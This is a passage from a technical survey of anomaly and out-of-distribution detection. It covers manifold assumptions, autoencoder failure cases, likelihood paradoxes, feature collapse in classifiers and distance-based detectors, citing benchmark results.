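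The pieces may not be smooth either. Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and Scolamiero (2025), in *Testing the variety hypothesis*, note that real datasets often contain sharp points or places where parts of different dimensions meet. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, looked for such places in four language models (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B), each of which represents every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a point. Around each point, they counted how many others fell within a growing radius. On a smooth, gently curved surface, the logarithm of this count rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the radius, and the slope is the dimension. In all four models, the slope changed significantly around some of the points. The test can't distinguish a sharp point from a very tight bend, and it covers single words or word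 fragments, not whole texts. Even so, the assumption that data lie on one smooth surface of a single dimension is poorly supported for both images and language.

### What the surface offers and what it costs

Following a surface is attractive because the amount of data needed may depend on the surface's dimension rather than the number of pixels. Pope and colleagues tested this by training networks to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds. When the image size was fixed, the networks needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy on pictures with a higher intrinsic dimension. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side while keeping the intrinsic dimension fixed made almost no difference.

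That experiment was about classification, but Brown and colleagues point to a similar result for density estimation, in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the surface the data lie on. We can therefore repeat the earlier calculation for a density with bounded curvature, using the intrinsic dimension instead of the full one. Halving the error takes about 360 times as much data if the intrinsic dimension is 13, and 1.5 × 10^20 times as much if it is 130. Both dimensions are published estimates for MNIST, so whether the manifold hypothesis makes the problem manageable depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

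A surface also has no volume, so if all the probability lies on one, the density in the full space is infinite there and zero everywhere else, and no threshold can define a useful level set. Adding random noise with a small standard deviation σ gives the surface some thickness and makes the density finite. At a point on a d-dimensional surface in a space of D dimensions, the density then grows roughly in proportion to

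σ^−(D−d)

as σ shrinks. With D = 3,072 and d = 26, halving the noise multiplies the density by about 10^917. Training for maximum likelihood rewards a model enormously for squeezing density against the surface, even if the model spreads it wrongly along the surface. Brown and colleagues describe this as manifold overfitting and note that even infinite data don't cure it.

The region has to be a tube around the estimated surface, wide enough to allow for noise and for errors in the surface's position. If normal points lie on the line y = x and a model learns y = x + 0.001, a region with no thickness excludes every normal point. In the example with 26 intrinsic dimensions, the tube has thickness in 3,046 directions, so doubling its radius multiplies its volume by 10^917. The tube's cross-section is a ball. If every pixel carries independent noise, the ball's radius must allow for the combined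 noise of all the pixels, so a large change in a single pixel can stay inside the tube.

### How an autoencoder supplies the region

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns such a surface from normal data. An encoder g compresses an input x into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder h tries to rebuild the input from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between x and h(g(x)). The decoder's outputs form a surface with at most as many dimensions as the code has numbers. A detector flags any input whose reconstruction error is above a threshold, so the normal region is a kind of tube around that surface. This relies on the network having learned to rebuild only normal inputs.

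Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, observe that minimising the error on normal data doesn't directly force a high error on anomalies. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the same problem, in which the set of inputs that the network reconstructs well includes the normal data but can extend far beyond them. Unlike a density model, which has a fixed total probability to distribute, an autoencoder can reconstruct any number of additional inputs without penalty.

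The simplest case has two readings that are always equal and lie between 0 and 10, so normal data fill a segment of the line y = x. An autoencoder with a single number as its code can encode a point as z = (x + y)/2 and decode it as (z, z). Its error is then

((x − y)/2)²,

which is 0 for every normal point. The point (5, 6) has an error of 0.25. The point (1000, 1000) has a code of 1,000, comes back as (1000, 1000) and has an error of 0, although it is about 1,400 from the nearest normal point. The network has learned the line and not the segment. If the normal readings were slightly noisy, (1000, 1000) would look more normal than almost all of them. Collecting a million more points between 0 and 10 would give the same line.

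Limiting the code to values between 0 and 10 would fix this example. But a longer code requires drawing a normal region in the space of codes, which brings back all the same difficulties on a smaller scale. An encoder also maps many different inputs to each code, so an anomaly can have an ordinary code. This problem is related to the feature collapse that affects classifiers.

### From the line to neural networks

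Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove the general version for linear methods. Principal component analysis finds the d perpendicular directions along which centred data vary most. If these are the columns of a matrix V, the reconstruction of a row of readings x is xVVᵀ. Take any combination of the directions, a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

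aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the reconstruction is perfect. The numbers in c can be as large as one likes, which puts a as far from the data as one likes. A fully trained linear autoencoder reconstructs the same flat surface, so the proof covers it too.

Most modern networks are not linear, but many use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no units left to switch on or off. The network is then linear there and can continue the surface in a straight line. Bouman and Heskes prove that this can happen for data on the diagonal y = x, and study more complicated cases with experiments.

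In experiments on two-dimensional data, small autoencoders compressed each point to a single number. When trained on one cluster of 100 points, the ReLU network reconstructed points in an area well outside the cluster almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the space the data occupied. When trained on two clusters, it had such an area between them. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, kept the surface from extending past a single cluster. With two clusters, they still left a strip in between where the error was lower than for many normal points. If a pump normally either idles or runs at full power, one stuck halfway could fall in such a strip and go undetected.

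In the test on images, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, using a code of two numbers, which can be plotted. They then decoded points from across the plane of codes and measured how well the network reconstructed the resulting images. One of these points, located away from the training digits, produced a shape that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. With a network trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

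These gaps are less dramatic than they look. Any image the decoder produces lies on the learned surface by construction, while real digits vary in many more than two ways and can't all lie on a two-dimensional surface. The result proves that false negatives exist and that an attacker could find them, but it doesn't measure how often anomalies from another source would get through. The problem areas also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and some disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes consider this the central difficulty, since an autoencoder can appear to work well while its user can't accurately judge whether it will fail on future data. They recommend searching the codes for badly placed areas of low error before relying on a detector.

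Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the same network and tested it on the seven digits it had not been trained on. The AUROC was 0.866, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Enlarging the code to nine numbers raised it to 0.893. Even in the larger network, the digit 1 had a small reconstruction error, probably because it lies among the shapes that the network must be able to produce to reconstruct 4, 5 and 7.

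### Too wide, too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues describe how the learned surface can include anomalies or leave out normal points. Suppose that normal data lie on two different lines through the origin. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both lines must also reconstruct the whole plane that contains them, including every anomaly in that plane. If the code is too short to represent a plane, the network reconstructs some normal points badly. The length of the code is therefore critical, but Klüttermann and colleagues point out that it is difficult to choose without labelled anomalies.

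Both faults appeared when Yamaç and colleagues trained networks on sharp photographs and tested them on damaged ones. A plain autoencoder copied almost anything, and its error was only about 8% higher for the strongest blur than for sharp images. A variational autoencoder, whose training restricts the codes more tightly, lost fine detail. Blurred images have little detail to lose, so their error was about one-ninth that of sharp ones. The variational autoencoder's average AUROC over seven kinds of blur was 0.133.

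Their remedy, Push and Pull, adds slightly damaged copies of normal images to the training. The network has to keep each reconstruction close to the undamaged original and at least a minimum distance from the damaged copy, and this minimum grows with the amount of damage. This raised the average AUROC for blur to 0.889. The training damage consisted of artificial blur, noise, resampling and compression, but the method also scored 0.946 for rain and 0.967 for underwater images. The mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of damage sampled in training, and the gain was much smaller when the anomalies were new kinds of object. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal at a time, a two-stage version reached 0.717, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.696.

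Another remedy, the normalized autoencoder, converts reconstruction error into a probability density, assigning higher density where error is lower. Because total probability is fixed, reducing the error in one place lowers the density elsewhere. This makes the autoencoder more like the models that gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on.

### Dense but almost never sampled

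The geometry of surfaces also suggests how those models could do this without generating a house number. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that simple images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the one containing the training images. A model can assign a very high density to such a surface and still give it almost no probability, because the volume around it is so small.

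Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. Normal data form a thin disc, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The anomalies form a needle, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The needle has a small share δ of the total probability. At the centre of each shape, the needle's density is higher than the disc's if ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁴, the needle's density is 100 times higher, yet only one sample in 10,000 comes from the needle. Each further dimension in which the anomalies have width ε instead of σ multiplies their density for a given probability by σ/ε. If that ratio is only 10, a surface with 20 fewer dimensions can have 10^20 times the density for the same probability.

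This also explains the direction of the paradox. The surface for CIFAR-10 photographs has more dimensions than the surface for house numbers, so a model trained on house numbers could give the photographs a high density only by giving them a lot of probability, and it would then generate them. Pope and colleagues' neighbour-based estimates are consistent with this order, at 9 to 19 dimensions for house numbers and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10.

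Kamkari and colleagues reject the view that a poorly fitted model is to blame, partly because their models gave anomalies higher likelihoods than the models' own samples. This shows that the effect isn't just a mismatch between the model and real normal images. But they also hold that the surfaces of normal and anomalous images don't overlap. If so, the model is wrong about house numbers, as Zhang and colleagues argued. Kamkari and colleagues' account is better read as explaining how an error can be negligible in probability but enormous in density. It doesn't explain why the error falls on house numbers in particular, and for that they rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about neighbouring pixels.

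### A test with two thresholds

If the explanation is right, high likelihood should count as normal only where the model's surface has enough dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues flag an image if its log-likelihood is below one threshold or its estimated intrinsic dimension is below another. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a slight change in the Gaussian values z changes the image by more than a cut-off. For a diffusion model, they adapt the method of Stanczuk and colleagues.

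The table gives their AUROCs. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Normal / anomalous | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| Clothes / digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
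| Clothes / Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| Digits / clothes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on the best-known failures is large, and the test needs no second model or image compressor. But the measure inflates the improvement. For each false alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues take the pair of thresholds that detects the most anomalies, and finding that pair requires labelled anomalies. The dimension threshold can be set so low that it never flags anything, which leaves the plain likelihood test, so by this measure two thresholds can never do worse than likelihood alone. The likelihood can also be ignored, which would give about 0.5 even if the dimension estimates were random, so 0.655 for faces is a modest result.

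The dimension estimates are doubtful. No single cut-off worked for every dataset, so Kamkari and colleagues set the cut-off so that the estimates matched those of a neighbour-based method on the training images. In the same year, *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* tested Stanczuk and colleagues' estimator, with its original settings, on artificial data with 10, 25 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space. The estimator was off by 74 dimensions on average, because its estimates were close to 100 for everything. The paper's newer estimator did much better on artificial data, but its estimates for images depended strongly on the type of network. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) describes the statistical theory of such estimators as still developing.

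Kamkari and colleagues reply that the test only needs to rank images correctly by dimension, not to get the values right. That is reasonable, but a ranking can be useful without measuring dimension. The newer estimator's values had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with PNG file size in four image collections. The dimension threshold may work partly because it recognises simple images, as the correction based on compressed size does.

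### Three gaps between examples and normality

The first gap is between the sample and the true surface. Training images are isolated points, and some stretches of the surface have none nearby. To accept rare normal inputs, a network has to extend the surface into those stretches. Bouman and Heskes found a case where this worked. At the edge of the codes for the digit 1, an area with low error but few training images decoded to a 1 written at an unusual slant. More data narrow this gap, at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension.

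The gap between the true surface and the learned one comes from the model. Its tendency to extend a surface produced the slanted 1, and also leads it to accept (1000, 1000) and the mixture of 0 and 1. More normal data may not help, as the line example shows, because the unwanted part of the surface lies where there are no normal data. Methods such as Push and Pull address this gap by penalising low error away from the data.

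Even if the surface were known perfectly, distance from it would not always show whether a point is normal in meaning. A pump that runs at full power when it should be switched off gives readings exactly on the normal surface. If its detector doesn't also receive the schedule, the distance to the surface is zero and no better fit will raise it. Under covariate shift, normal data can move off the surface. If a new camera adds a little grain to every photograph, all the images move off it, even though their content is still normal. Solving these problems requires different measurements, or a representation in which a change of meaning moves a point further than a change of camera does.

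## Does drawing the region in a network's learned features help?

An obvious approach is to draw the normal region around the features a classifier computes for the training images. Detectors usually take these features from the last layer before the class scores, which holds between a few dozen and a few thousand numbers per image.

### Ellipsoids, neighbours and boxes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, place one ellipsoid around each class. Let f(x) be the list of features for image x, μ_c the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together within classes. The score is

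M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ].

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, so anomalies should have low scores. For the pump example, with one class and two features, this is −D². All classes share one Σ, so their ellipsoids have the same shape. Sharing Σ allows it to be estimated from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images rather than the 5,000 in each class, which helps because Σ has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features.

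Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the anomalies. The AUROC was 0.939, compared with only about 0.06 for the likelihood of flows trained on pixels, on the same pair of datasets. The FPR95 was still 45.5%. Nudging each image in the direction that raises its score and combining scores from several layers improved the AUROC to 0.991 and the FPR95 to 3.6%.

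An ellipsoid fits well if the features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption statistically and rejected it. Their detector makes no assumption about shape. It divides each image's features by their overall length, which puts every image on a sphere of radius 1, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image:

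r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖, where z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖.

It flags the image if r_k is above a threshold set on normal data. For CIFAR-10, k was 50.

With the same CIFAR-10 network and five collections of anomalies, the average FPR95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, including house numbers, where it accepted 9% of the anomalies and nearest neighbours accepted 28%. Nearest neighbours had the lower average because of two collections of scenes. They accepted 18% of the anomalies in one, compared with 68% for Mahalanobis distance, and 48% in the other, compared with 84%. Changing the training made more difference than changing the score. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, reduced the average for nearest neighbours from 29% to 11%.

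Boxes are the cheapest option. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build a monitor that runs alongside a classifier:

1. For each class, collect the features of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Group these features into clusters.
3. Around each cluster, draw the tightest box, which runs from the lowest to the highest value of every feature.
4. When a new image arrives, let the network choose a class, and accept the image only if its features fall inside one of that class's boxes.

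The monitor never flags an image used to build it, but new normal images can fall outside its boxes. When a new value of one feature is ranked with n earlier values, every rank is equally likely, so the new value is below the lowest or above the highest with probability 2/(n + 1). If a single box encloses 5,000 images with 84 independent features, about 3% of new normal images fall outside it. With 2,048 features, 56% do. With 84 features but only 1,000 images, 15% do. This agrees with Henzinger and colleagues' finding for German traffic signs that boxes built from fewer than 1,000 images per class had not stabilised. They enlarged the boxes by 10%.

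They also tried balls, which were too coarse because different features have different ranges. "Octagons" add diagonal limits to the box for every pair of features. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers caught more new classes than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Part of the boxes' advantage comes from using four layers instead of one.

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based detectors easily catch far-OOD images, which look nothing like the training images. It also reports that they do poorly on near-OOD images, which belong to new classes but otherwise resemble the training data. The features of near-OOD images tend to stay close to those of normal images. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports the same weakness for Mahalanobis distance, and better results with nearest neighbours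 for both kinds of anomaly. But even with contrastive training, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10 images.

### Changes that a feature cannot register

The simplest feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. If a change h is at right angles to w, then w·(x + h) = w·x, however large h is.

Suppose a network learns to tell whether the pump is idling or running at full power. Temperature and pressure are both higher at full power, so the network needs only one feature, the sum of the two readings, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The pump's faulty reading was 1.5 standard deviations above average in temperature and 1.5 below in pressure, so its sum is 0, the same as for an average reading. A region drawn around the sum therefore can't catch this fault, although the ellipse did.

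van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, describe feature collapse as the mapping of normal and anomalous inputs to the same location in feature space. They illustrate it with a network that separates two clusters in a plane. The network squeezes the plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters lands on top of one of them.

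The number of classes limits how many directions a classifier needs. From the features z, the last layer computes a score w_c·z + b_c for each class c and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. With C classes there are C − 1 independent differences,

(w_c − w_1)·z + (b_c − b_1), for c = 2, …, C.

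If z moves at right angles to all the vectors w_c − w_1, no probability changes. A network with ten classes and 512 features therefore uses at most 9 directions for its answer, and its features may or may not vary along the other 503.

Training tends to remove the variation in those other directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two classes and a linear network with features z = Ax and score w·z. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the squared size of w and A. The score equals v·x, where v = Aᵀw, and for any given v, the penalty is smallest when every row of A is a multiple of v. The features then vary along only one direction, which matches C − 1 for two classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues also say that v points from one class centre to the other. That requires an extra condition on the noise, because correlated noise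 can tilt the best v, but the features vary along one direction even without that condition.

There is no such simple proof for deep networks, but late in training they often approach a state called neural collapse. The features of the images in each class converge on their class average, so the only remaining variation is between the averages. With C classes, the averages vary along at most C − 1 directions, just as three points always lie in a plane.

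### Networks trained on one kind of image

Collapse should do the most harm when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. The colours and texture that the slides share don't help to tell one tissue from another. But a network trained on CIFAR-10 has to distinguish animals from vehicles, so more of what it learns also applies to other images.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network that keeps only the information needed for its labels must discard all information that identifies the domain, if the two are independent. Real networks do not compress their inputs this perfectly, so the proof describes an extreme case.

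They tested how close real networks come to it, using two kinds of anomaly for each collection of normal images. Some were images of classes held back from training, such as forests for a satellite-image classifier trained on other kinds of land. Others came from different domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. The main detectors used a ResNet trained first on ImageNet and then on the normal classes. For comparison, a nearest-neighbour detector used features from DINOv2, a network already trained without labels on a very wide range of images, which they did not train further.

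The table gives false alarm rates in per cent, at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. This is also called FPR95, but with the roles of normal and anomalous images swapped. Each cell gives the rate for held-back classes first, then the rate for other domains.

| Normal images | ResNet, Mahalanobis | ResNet, nearest neighbours | Unchanged DINOv2, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 40.8 / 12.5 | 40.0 / 13.2 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
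| Kidney tissue | 91.4 / 3.8 | 92.6 / 31.6 | 89.3 / 0.0 |
| Satellite images | 51.4 / 13.7 | 48.4 / 31.3 | 69.1 / 0.3 |
| Food | 76.8 / 52.1 | 73.3 / 62.7 | 80.0 / 0.6 |
| Waste for sorting | 59.8 / 13.9 | 77.9 / 33.3 | 87.2 / 0.4 |
| Rocks | 83.1 / 44.2 | 77.3 / 61.8 | 91.9 / 6.6 |

The nearest-neighbour detector on the colon network had to flag 27% of normal tissue images to catch 95% of handwritten digits, even though digits look nothing like colon tissue. DINOv2 features separated digits from tissue almost perfectly, but on most held-back classes they were no better than the colon network's features, and often much worse, because they had not learned the differences between tissues.

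*Beyond the Class Subspace* measured the collapse with the effective rank, which equals m when the variance is spread equally over m directions. In six of eight collections, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. For colon tissue, which had six training classes, it was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048.

The collapse was incomplete, however. In 38 of 40 training runs, images from other domains varied more outside the class directions than normal images did. This variation is small, so it barely affects ordinary distances, but Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which normal data vary little. This probably explains why Mahalanobis distance did better on other domains in every row of the table.

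The rocks had some of the worst results, and these are harder to explain because the network had not collapsed. The effective rank of its features was about 62 times the number of classes. One possible reason is that there were only about 1,550 training images for 2,048 features, too few to determine the features' covariance matrix. Avoiding collapse is therefore not sufficient for good detection, though it may be necessary.

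### Which features reveal the anomaly?

A detector can fail because the features do not distinguish anomalies from normal data, or because it gives too much weight to features that don't help. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate these two causes with experiments that use the anomalies themselves. They used four networks trained on ImageNet (two ResNets and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches). The anomalies were photographs of new kinds of object (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist.

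For each network and collection, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both normal and anomalous images. They estimated the error caused by indistinguishable features as one minus the oracle's AUROC on new images. On the difficult collections, even the oracle could not fully separate anomalies from normal images. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. Strictly, it is a limit only for linear classifiers, since a curved boundary can sometimes separate points that a flat one cannot.

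To estimate how much error irrelevant features cause, they found the main directions of variation in the normal and anomalous features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC against those anomalies. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features contained the information needed to detect the anomalies, but irrelevant dimensions masked it.

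For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best against ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. So someone who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't get the 10-point gain by choosing directions in advance.

Even the right shape for the ellipsoid depends on the anomalies. Li and colleagues gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance from the class centres. The model fit normal ImageNet features less well as a result, but it detected anomalies better at every step. But Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance worked better than ordinary distance with a network trained on CIFAR-10.

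The clearest example of indistinguishable features comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a small ResNet on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the anomalies. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training did not reward the features needed to tell cats from dogs. The network needs only two directions in feature space to separate three classes, and features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks can apply equally well to dogs.

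### Making the network preserve distances

One reply to feature collapse is to forbid it during training. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the requirement as a bi-Lipschitz constraint. For any two inputs x and x′,

K_L d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U d(x, x′),

where d is a distance between inputs and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents clearly different inputs from sharing the same features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way.

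The usual method combines two techniques. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches them by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1, then

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖.

The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such layers with c = 0.5, distances can shrink by a factor of 1,024.

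The guarantee also requires the number of features to stay the same, and classifiers normally reduce it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a network that reduces images of 3,072 numbers to 640 features. No continuous function can map 3,072 dimensions into 640 without sending some different inputs to the same point, so no positive K_L can hold for every pair of possible images. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the usual theory holds only under conditions that practical networks do not meet. It proves a weaker result, in which the lower limit applies to the low-frequency part of an image, meaning its broad patterns of light and colour.

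The constraint seems to help detect some anomalies. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a constrained network on CIFAR-10 and fitted one Gaussian per class to its features. This gave an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting house numbers and 0.913 for detecting CIFAR-100 images. An unconstrained network, with images scored by how uncertain its class probabilities were, gave 0.944 and 0.894. But the two methods differ in both training and score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

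van Amersfoort and colleagues report a more dramatic difference for a method that places a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of the features. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498 without. Here too something else changed, because the constrained and unconstrained networks had different designs. With a second method and the same two designs, the AUROC was 0.958 with the constraint and 0.876 without.

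*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tested the parts of the constraint separately. The constraint reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections, and improved detection for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of medical tissue images. It also made the networks less accurate when conditions changed. For example, a digit classifier that has to preserve colour does worse on digits in new colours, although colour is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

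A deeper difficulty is choosing the distance d. Spectral normalisation preserves the ordinary distance between lists of pixel values, but *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Take a 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by 0.2 moves the image by 0.2 × √3072, or about 11. Turning a 4 by 4 patch from black to white moves it by √48, or about 7. Brightening leaves the image's content unchanged, while the white patch could be a defect. A network that preserved pixel distances faithfully would therefore treat the harmless change as the larger one, which learned features were meant to avoid.

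### Refitting the class regions

Some recent methods keep class regions but let them vary more. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that represents each class by several prototypes, points that training images of the class should lie near. When Peng and colleagues gave each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 six prototypes, they found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes in almost the same place. Leopards and tigers were among the classes affected.

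They therefore choose the number of prototypes separately for each class. Before training, they fit mixtures of Gaussians to the class's DINOv2 features and pick the number k that minimises

N(k) ln n − 2 ln L(k),

where n is the number of images, N(k) the number of adjustable values in the mixture and L(k) its likelihood. An extra Gaussian has to improve the fit enough to justify its extra values. This offers an answer to the question of how many balls to use for a pump with several states.

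The final detector measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class average and divides it by 1 + α × Conf(c), where Conf(c) is higher for classes with compact, well-separated prototypes and α sets the strength of the effect. Each class still has a single ellipsoid, with the same shape as the others but its own size. The prototypes can improve the features, but they don't let the region follow a class that has several separate clusters.

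Another intuitive idea is to pull each new image's features towards the nearest class region before scoring it, so that normal images end up firmly inside. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show why this can fail. Suppose that higher scores mean more normal, and that a normal image scores 0.6 and an anomaly 0.5. If the pull raises them to 0.7 and 0.8, both look more normal but their order is now wrong. Wang and Xiao prove that, when there are no ties,

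change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled,

where each pair consists of one normal image and one anomaly. In their experiments, a rule that improved the AUROC on one held-out set consistently lowered it on the target benchmarks. Li and colleagues' choice of directions failed to transfer in much the same way.

### Borrowing features from a broader network

Training on more varied images addresses the cause of collapse more directly, since a network that has to distinguish many things keeps more directions. Charpentier and colleagues compared detectors for CIFAR-100 with and without pretraining on ImageNet. On their detection measure, where 100 is perfect, ImageNet pretraining raised one method from 80.0 to 90.2 and another from 85.8 to 89.1. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself raised the first method only to 81.7 and lowered the second to 76.9, so the variety of the images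 seems to matter more than the extra training.

Further training on a narrow task can undo the benefit. When Yang, Kar and colleagues continued training DINOv2 on a single domain, its effective rank fell and false alarms generally rose. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, they therefore use two separate networks. An unchanged DINOv2 filters out images from other domains by rejecting any image whose distance to its 50th nearest training image exceeds a threshold, set so that 99% of the training images are accepted. A detector using the specialised network's features then checks the remaining images for new classes.

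For colon tissue with nearest neighbours as the second stage, the filter cut the false alarm rate for other domains from 13.2% to 0.2%, but the rate for held-back classes hardly changed, at 41.5%. The anomalies it separated well included chest X-rays, which Yang, Kar and colleagues had chosen because DINOv2 was unlikely to have been trained on such images. However, a good representation does not protect a region from contaminated training data. The filter helped much less with rocks, where the false alarm rate was still 52.5%, because a few odd training images, such as one of a marble countertop, had pushed the threshold far out. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced the rate to 27.9%.

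*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses DINOv2 only during training, which avoids running two networks afterwards. While it trains, the specialised network also learns to predict the part of DINOv2's features for each image that remains after removing the directions that separate the classes. Averaged over eight collections, this lowered the ResNet's false alarm rate with Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for held-back classes. The unchanged DINOv2 had rates of 1.1% and 81.2%. The method recovers about half of DINOv2's advantage on other domains and also improves detection of held-back classes, but 59.1% is still far too high for most uses.

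Supervised contrastive training helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but not here, where its false alarm rate for other domains was 32.0%. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, contrastive training also did worse than ordinary training. Some of that difference may be because the contrastive network was trained from scratch, while the ordinary one was pretrained on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues tested whether scale alone would solve the problem, using twelve networks of different sizes and kinds of pretraining. Larger networks with more varied pretraining did better, but performance on ImageNet-OOD improved very slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle, a classifier that had already seen examples of the anomalies, had an AUROC below 0.95. The best ordinary detector was clearly worse than the oracle. Choosing directions with knowledge of the anomalies recovered much of the difference, so irrelevant features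 remain a problem in very large networks.

Pretrained features suit factory inspection better than most tasks. In 2026 tests by Kim, Phee and Yoon, a flow fitted to such features had an AUROC of 0.91 on industrial defects. DINOv2 features averaged only 0.65 on the held-back classes in *Domain Feature Collapse*, although in both cases the anomalies belong to the same domain as the normal data. The likely reason is that good copies of one product look almost identical, so a scratch stands out, whereas two pictures of the same kind of food or rock can differ a great deal.

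A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can still miss many defects. If the scores of good and defective products follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 60% of defects when it flags 5% of good products.

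## Can normal data alone decide what counts as an anomaly?

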